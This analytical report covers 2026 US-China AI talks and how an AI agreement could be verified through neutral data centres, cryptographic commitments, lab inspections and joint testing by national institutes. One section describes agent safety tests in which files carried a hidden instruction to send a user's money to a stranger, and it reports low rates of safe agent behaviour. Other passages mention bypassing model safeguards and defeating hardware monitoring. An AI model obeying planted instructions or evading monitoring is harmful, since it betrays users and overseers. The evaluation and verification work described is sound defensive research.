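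US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed trade and AI on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session therefore seems to have taken place at the American bank's headquarters.

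Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 26 September Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that the dialogue would continue and that the governments would set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions. In the American version, the subject is "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the next exchange is to take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese version has "AI" and "in November 2026". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government evidently did not feel bound to use it in English.

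In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that the coming meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen was supposed to advance the dialogue. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

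The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific governments. It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. Bessent's account of the trip, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention a separate session, so the governments may have counted the leaders' own conversation as the round or missed the date. Any session in Shenzhen would have been on Chinese soil, and there is no evidence that a third state has been involved since May.

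The main result was an understanding on military AI, which extends the Lima agreement beyond nuclear weapons. Bessent described it in two ways in the same interview, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The second version is much narrower, because it would allow an AI system to choose targets by itself once a human had approved the operation. Xi also called in Shenzhen for human control of the technology, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An outside drafter could have asked Trump and Xi which of Bessent's versions they meant, but their own officials could have done so too.

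### Whether direct talks leave work for a host

The events of 2026 could suggest that third-country hosts are unnecessary. In six months the United States and China agreed on a dialogue, an incident channel and a principle for military AI, which is more than they had achieved at any international summit. Their leaders met in Shenzhen even though, three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Analysts told CBS News in September that the new working groups mattered even without a breakthrough, because they could keep disputes from escalating. On the Chinese side, Fudan University (2026) similarly welcomed a more pragmatic framework for talking about AI after the May summit.

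The other reading is that all this depends on Xi and Trump getting along. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi describes the task as carrying out the consensus he and Trump reached. Biden's AI dialogue with Xi stopped after one round, and the Trump administration took more than a year to start another. The current AI talks also share negotiators and a timetable with the trade talks, so a quarrel about tariffs could interrupt them. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington as threats to the détente.

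China has cut off talks of this kind before. It cancelled several military meetings in August 2022 after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and it suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. The second reading is therefore right that the channel is fragile, but a neutral host would not necessarily keep it open. China stopped those talks in protest, and an invitation to meet in Geneva would not have changed that decision.

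The trade negotiations are better evidence of how a host can help when relations are bad. In April 2025 the United States and China raised their tariffs on each other above 100 percent. Neither wanted to be seen travelling to the other's capital, so Bessent and He met in Geneva on 10 and 11 May and agreed to cut most of the increase for ninety days. They held their next four rounds in London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. By September 2026 relations were much warmer, and they could meet in New York. Third countries were useful when relations were worst, but three of the five hosts belonged to NATO, including Sweden. As at Reykjavik in 1986, meeting in a third country mattered more to the rivals than whether that country was neutral.

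The incident channel could also leave governments unsure whether to trust each other's reassurances. If China warned the United States that a Chinese model was attacking foreign networks, American officials would probably believe it, since the admission would embarrass Beijing. They would have more reason to doubt a second message that the problem was under control. A third state could credibly vouch for that message only if its specialists had examined the system, and hosting summits does not give them that access.

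Supporting unofficial contact seems the most promising role for a host. Scientists can keep meeting after ministers have stopped, as the Group of Scientific Experts did in the early 1980s, but governments had given that group a mandate. The Singapore meeting produced an agenda but no comparable group. The UN's scientific panel comes closer, with both American and Chinese members, but in February 2026 the United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing it.

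### What neutrality does for Switzerland

Swiss opinion is divided on whether neutrality is an advantage in AI. The Swissinfo article *In AI arms race, Swiss neutrality is double-edged sword* (Zhang, 2026) describes the country's rise as a hub with an unusually high density of AI researchers and companies. Switzerland offers them neutrality, along with stability, good universities and high salaries. Neutrality also helps Geneva attract conferences, and the government openly hopes that the 2027 summit will promote Swiss science and business as well as diplomacy.

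Neutrality offers little protection to a country that depends on one side's technology. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in Zurich. Swiss universities released their own language model, Apertus, in September 2025, but they trained it on a supercomputer with American chips. The Biden administration also left Switzerland off its list of close partners for chip exports. The omission had little direct effect because the Trump administration soon withdrew the export rule, but it alarmed the Swiss, who had assumed that good relations with Washington would secure them a place.

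Stricter neutrality would not have solved this. The initiative that voters rejected in September 2026 was about wars and military alliances, whereas the United States restricts chip sales to China in peacetime. Even if Switzerland had adopted the initiative, the United States could still have pressed it to stop a Zurich data centre from serving Chinese customers. If Switzerland gave in, Beijing might trust it less as a host, but if it refused, its universities could have trouble buying their next supercomputer.

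## Who would test models and inspect data centres under an AI agreement

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would want evidence that the other was complying, and satellite pictures of data centres would not be enough. Someone would have to count chips, examine records of how they had been used and test the finished models. A third state could do some of this work, much as Sweden monitored nuclear tests, but two recent proposals differ sharply on whether a third state would be needed.

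### What would need checking

An advanced AI model is the product of a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips work through huge amounts of data, often for months. Engineers call the use of a finished model inference. An agreement could restrict either activity, so inspectors might have to answer several kinds of question:

- **Chips:** How many advanced chips does each country have, where are they, and are they training models or only running them?
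- **Training runs:** Is anyone using more computation than the agreement allows, or different code and data from what they declared?
- **Model behaviour:** What can a finished model do, and is the model running in a data centre the same one that passed the tests?

Chips are the easiest to check because they are physical objects from a small number of suppliers, while training runs are harder. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a modest agreement in which both countries would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors follow them, with no limit on what either could build. Even then, monitors might ask for records of how the chips were connected, how busy they were and what was passing through the network. Those records could also reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and which sites did military work.

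Daley expects this to cause a feedback loop. A government that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, which leaves its rival less certain and gives the rival's politicians grounds to demand more access. Limits based on computation also go out of date. Better training methods get the same abilities from fewer chips, and a trained model can do more if it has more computing time to reason.

In the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues estimate that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, because weapons move around and armies want to keep them secret.

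### Who inspected under earlier treaties

The parties to an AI agreement could inspect each other, or give the job to a new organisation, an existing one or a third state. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, looks at what earlier treaties did, using an Alva Myrdal Centre database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. The paper is a quick first analysis that came out of a two-day research event in April 2026.

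They found that bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors in 95 percent of cases and inspectors from a new or existing organisation in 4.9 percent. In multilateral treaties, organisations supplied the inspectors in 47.4 percent of cases. These percentages must refer to mechanisms rather than treaties, since no whole number of treaties out of 33 or fewer comes to 4.9 percent. One treaty can therefore count several times, and many of the bilateral cases presumably come from a few American–Soviet agreements, so the 95 percent mostly reflects what the two superpowers preferred.

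Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A US–China agreement on the same pattern would send American inspectors to Chinese data centres and Chinese inspectors to American ones, and no one else would have a formal role.

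Having countries inspect each other would become unwieldy in a wider agreement. Two countries need only two inspection teams, but if ten countries each inspected the other nine, they would need ninety. A common inspectorate avoids this, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say its findings are also harder to dismiss as political. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague has about a hundred inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

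Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new AI organisation instead of giving the atomic agency more work. It would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Unusual readings would automatically trigger a visit from its inspectors, because governments have tended not to demand inspections when a great power protects the suspect. The design is sensible, but the data do not show that a wider treaty would produce it. More than half of the multilateral mechanisms had no institutional inspectors.

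None of the database's three categories covers inspection by a third state. The database starts too late to include the Swedish and Swiss officers who inspected Korean ports in the 1950s, and the six-nation offer of 1986 never became a treaty. Even so, inspection by a third state was evidently too rare in the decades the database covers to need its own category.

### The Oxford scheme

Harack and colleagues want one country to be able to check another's computations without seeing them. They call the country under inspection the Prover and the other the Verifier, and in a mutual agreement each would play both parts. The scheme works roughly like this:

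1. Both countries inspect the hardware in the Prover's data centre and then monitor it continuously, so that nobody can secretly alter it.
2. As the data centre works, the hardware produces "cryptographic commitments" to its code, data and models. A commitment is a short string calculated from a file. It does not reveal what the file contains, but if anyone changes the file, the string no longer matches.
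3. The Prover later takes the real files to a second data centre on neutral ground, which both countries have inspected and both control. Computers there confirm that the files match the earlier commitments.
4. The Verifier's tests run on the files. Both sides can review the testing code beforehand, but the Prover does not see the secret test questions and the Verifier does not see the files.
5. Only the result leaves the building, and it could be as little as a yes or a no.

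The commitments in step 2 could come from "confidential computing", a feature of some recent AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, that protects data while the chip works on it. They could also come from new devices on the network cables outside the chips, which could use older, simpler technology that both countries could examine or even manufacture together. Harack and colleagues think these devices might take as little as several months of focused work, although the cost and difficulty of installing them everywhere are unknown. Adding new features to the chips themselves would take years, and nobody can fully check the structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

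The Verifier could test a random sample of the files. If 1 percent of a data centre's computations broke the rules, the chance of 300 random checks all being clean would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so 300 clean checks would be good evidence that the violation rate was below 1 percent. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the data centre. But a single forbidden training run could matter more than thousands of small violations, and a random sample cannot include chips that the Prover never declared.

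If the tests gave an unclear answer, human assessors could examine selected material inside the neutral building. Their memories can't be wiped afterwards as a computer's can, so they might have to accept a ban on working for AI companies for some years. Under the most extreme restrictions, they would live for years in places cut off from outside networks, which Harack and colleagues think unworkable in most circumstances.

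A third state's clearest role in either proposal is to host the neutral building. A rival that hosted the building could watch the signals coming out, control who went in and seize it if the agreement collapsed. Harack and colleagues conclude that a neutral state might be one of the best hosts. They expect the host to gain little power, especially if several countries had such buildings and none could threaten to shut down the whole system.

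They also describe a more ambitious version, in which the rivals would gradually move much of their computing power to neutral territory. A country that abandoned the agreement would then lose those chips. The host's reliability would matter far more in this version, because it would have custody of the chips as well as hosting them. Both rivals would worry about a decision like Turkey's early release of the Mariupol commanders.

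It is still unclear whether anyone could build even the smaller version. The building would hold both countries' most valuable models, so it would attract the best spies in the world. Harack and colleagues think construction could start at once, but they know of no public, robust solution to some of the security problems.

### Whole-Lab Inspection

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A commentary published eight days later, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), proposes to do the job mainly with people:

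1. The United States and China admit each other's inspectors to their leading AI companies and data centres.
2. The inspectors can read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of how the company uses its chips. AI agents help them search this material.
3. They also work on site, where they question employees and examine the hardware.
4. Auditors obtain production and sales records from the main chip suppliers and compare the total with the chips in declared data centres. Satellite images and electricity use provide a further check.
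5. The inspectors look for whatever the agreement bans, such as AI systems that develop their successors with little human involvement.

The main advantage of this plan is that it could start soon, because companies already keep most of these records. It also has the parties inspect each other, as is usual in bilateral agreements.

An obvious objection is that each country would be showing its rival its most valuable industrial secrets. The commentary replies that these secrets leak anyway, because employees change jobs, spies can bribe them and hackers can break in. That is probably true of many secrets, but a government that tolerates some theft may still refuse to hand everything over. AI companies also do secret work for their governments. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic's engineers reportedly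 help the National Security Agency use one of the company's models in cyber operations. Inspectors who read a company's code and messages would also learn much more than the American and Russian inspectors the commentary cites, who counted warheads at each other's bases.

### Where a third state could help

Whole-Lab Inspection has no role for a third state as it stands, but one could be added.

| Job | Oxford scheme | Whole-Lab Inspection |
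| --- | --- | --- |
| Site | Host the neutral data centre | None, because inspectors go to the companies |
| Staff | Provide technicians and human assessors | Read the most sensitive files in place of the rival's officials |
| Hardware checks | Help to make or examine the monitoring devices | Help to collect and check chip suppliers' records |
| Rulings | Decide when an unclear result justifies human examination | Decide whether a disputed project breaks the rules |

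Replacing some American and Chinese inspectors with neutral ones, such as Swiss or Indian inspectors, would weaken the objection about secrets. An Indian engineer who read OpenAI's code would have less reason than a Chinese official to pass it to a Chinese company. But the United States would have to believe that, and China would have to accept the engineer's word that the code contained nothing forbidden. The Oxford scheme tries to avoid both problems by automating most of the reading.

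Chip records would come largely from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. None of them is neutral between the United States and China, and Japan, South Korea and the EU have signed the Pax Silica Declaration. China would probably want its own auditors to see the records, and its claim to Taiwan would make that especially awkward to arrange.

Technology helps least with making rulings. Daley imagines an agreement on training runs with a technical secretariat that both countries govern. If each country appointed half of the secretariat's members, it could deadlock, as the Supervisory Commission in Korea did. A chair from a third state could break ties, but a government could still ignore a ruling and keep inspectors out of its data centre.

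### What the national institutes have tested

Several governments already have institutes that test AI models. In November 2024, ten members formed what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its best-practice document lists them as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States (NAAIMES, 2026); China is not a member.

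The network has published three joint testing exercises. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the second, which examined how well models' safeguards work in languages from Cantonese to Telugu. The third and largest tested agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information, while Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) led the part on cybersecurity.

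For Singapore's part of the testing, the institutes collected about 160 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The tools were simulated, so no money could move. Two models acted as agents, two more judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people checked the judgements.

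According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the better of the two agents behaved safely in at most 57 percent of tasks in any language, and the other in at most 35 percent. An earlier exercise based on conversation found rates of safe behaviour of up to 99 percent, but it used different models and topics. The judges were unreliable, disagreeing with the human checkers in about 23 and 28 percent of cases, and in most languages they were more lenient.

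An inspector could not accuse a country of breaking a treaty based on results from a judge that is wrong about a quarter of the time, so people would have to review many of the results. In the cybersecurity part, the agents ran into faults in the test machines in 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so the tests may have understated the agents' abilities. Under a treaty, that kind of error could let a forbidden model pass. The institutes were trying to improve their methods and did not name the models, so it would be unfair to judge the exercise as an inspection.

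The results also gave Washington and Beijing no shared evidence. Neither the United States, which is a member, nor China is on the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises. The tests covered Mandarin, but no Chinese institute took part. The seismic trials of the 1980s, by contrast, had data centres in both Moscow and Virginia.

The work was also unevenly divided. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded every institute's documented role in all three exercises and found that the institutes in charge also ran the models. For the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools they needed, and translated and checked material in Kiswahili. It also contributed to the cybersecurity analysis, but there is no record of it running a model. A neutral state without its own computing power could likewise end up writing good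 tasks that others run on the models.

Singapore is the strongest candidate for an outside tester because it has designed and run a large exercise. Its government clearly wants such a role. Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, named evaluation in a speech as an area where countries could agree (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). In October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting serious AI incidents (AsiaOne, 2026, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*). Incident reporting would be an easier start than inspection because governments and companies would decide what to hand over. However, Singapore has signed both American declarations on AI supply chains, so China might object to it as an inspector.

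### The suspension of June 2026

Adan and colleagues argue that an independent evaluator needs freedom to reach and publish its own conclusions, the ability to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep doing so. All three depend on access to the models. In June 2026 the United States showed that it could quickly cut off that access.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company now needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said it understood that officials were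 worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but disagreed that this justified a recall. AISI had helped to test those safeguards before the launch.

The Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the directive on 30 June. Fable was available worldwide again the next day. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos, but the EU lost it days later. Chatham House points out that the restrictions also covered AI safety institutes outside the United States.

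The directive is strong evidence that foreign testers depend on American permission, because it applied even to close allies. It is weaker evidence about how testing would work under a treaty, which could oblige the United States to admit testers. The University of Surrey therefore advises countries to negotiate access between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. But a government could still break such a promise quickly. Testers' access would be more secure if the models were already in a building that the United States did not control. This supports the case for the neutral data centre, though the loss of control also gives the United States a reason to resist it.

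Testers can also lose access without an order. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. Comparable American bodies did get it. AISI had tested an earlier version in April, which became the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network. Anthropic has not publicly explained the change, and one missed test may not reflect a policy. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release, and in December CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported on British tests of that model and its successor.

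Chinese models pose less of a problem once they are public. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that anyone can obtain Chinese models close to the frontier at very low cost, because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A tester in Singapore or Geneva can run such a model without Beijing's permission. The tester would still need permission to examine unreleased models or see what happens inside a Chinese data centre, and an agreement on AI development would mostly concern these.

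### Chips and staff

A tester with access to a model still needs chips to run it on. Japan is planning a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips for its own AI models, and Brookings concludes that the cluster will remain exposed to American jurisdiction. If Japan can't avoid this, a small neutral state can't either. Buying Chinese chips would make it depend on China instead of the United States.

No third country makes advanced AI chips that both rivals could trust and neither could cut off. Neutral engineers could more realistically make the simpler monitoring devices in the Oxford scheme, but the neutral data centre would still need powerful chips to run large models. Its operators could install both American and Chinese chips and run each test on both. The United States and China could then each trust at least one of the results, though someone would have to explain any difference.

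Companies can fill some of these gaps. On 12 June, the same day as the American directive, Singapore signed an agreement with Microsoft to work on the safety and security of advanced models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). The agreement may be a good way for Singapore to learn, but China would probably not accept findings that depended on an American company's help.

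Staff would be expensive, but the rivals could easily afford them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international arms inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers on advanced AI. A hundred inspectors paid at the engineers' rates would cost $50 million to $300 million a year. Finding people whom both sides trusted would be harder. Many of the best candidates have worked for American or Chinese AI companies, and China would not regard a former OpenAI engineer as neutral just for being Swiss. A ban on returning to the industry, like the one proposed for some assessors in the Oxford scheme, would put off many candidates.

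### Whether better hardware makes neutrality unnecessary

However, if both countries can inspect the equipment and read the testing code, and the equipment releases only a verdict, they have little need to trust whoever runs the building. Neutral ground would still be useful, but the host's opinions would hardly matter. Zero-knowledge proofs could go further by letting a country prove that it had followed a rule without showing anyone the underlying data. Harack and colleagues consider them impractical at scale for now because they require an enormous amount of computation.

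The equipment is at an early stage. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo describes its own pilot, which records network traffic on a rack of Nvidia chips so that a checker can repeat the computations. Another firm, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. Both firms have an interest in the field's success, and testing a few racks is far from monitoring a national network of data centres. The case for Whole-Lab Inspection also starts from the equipment's weakness, because a government with physical control of its chips might extract their secret keys or use a laser to change the data inside them.

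People would still have to make some decisions even if the equipment worked perfectly. A mismatch between a file and its cryptographic commitment might mean cheating or a faulty cable. Daley argues that cryptography can limit what a test reveals but cannot determine who should judge ambiguous evidence or how much risk a government should accept. The 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections was also about acceptable risk, and better seismometers alone would not have settled it.

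Daley recommends that specialists test possible monitoring systems together before governments commit to positions, much as the seismologists in Geneva did. They took two decades, so he wants much shorter cycles and would let the work begin unofficially. A third state could host this joint testing sooner than it could test the most advanced models. American and Chinese engineers could try to defeat each other's monitoring devices on ordinary chips running public models, so neither side would have to reveal secrets. The two governments could also arrange this without a third state, since Bessent already expects their dialogue to compare methods of testing models.
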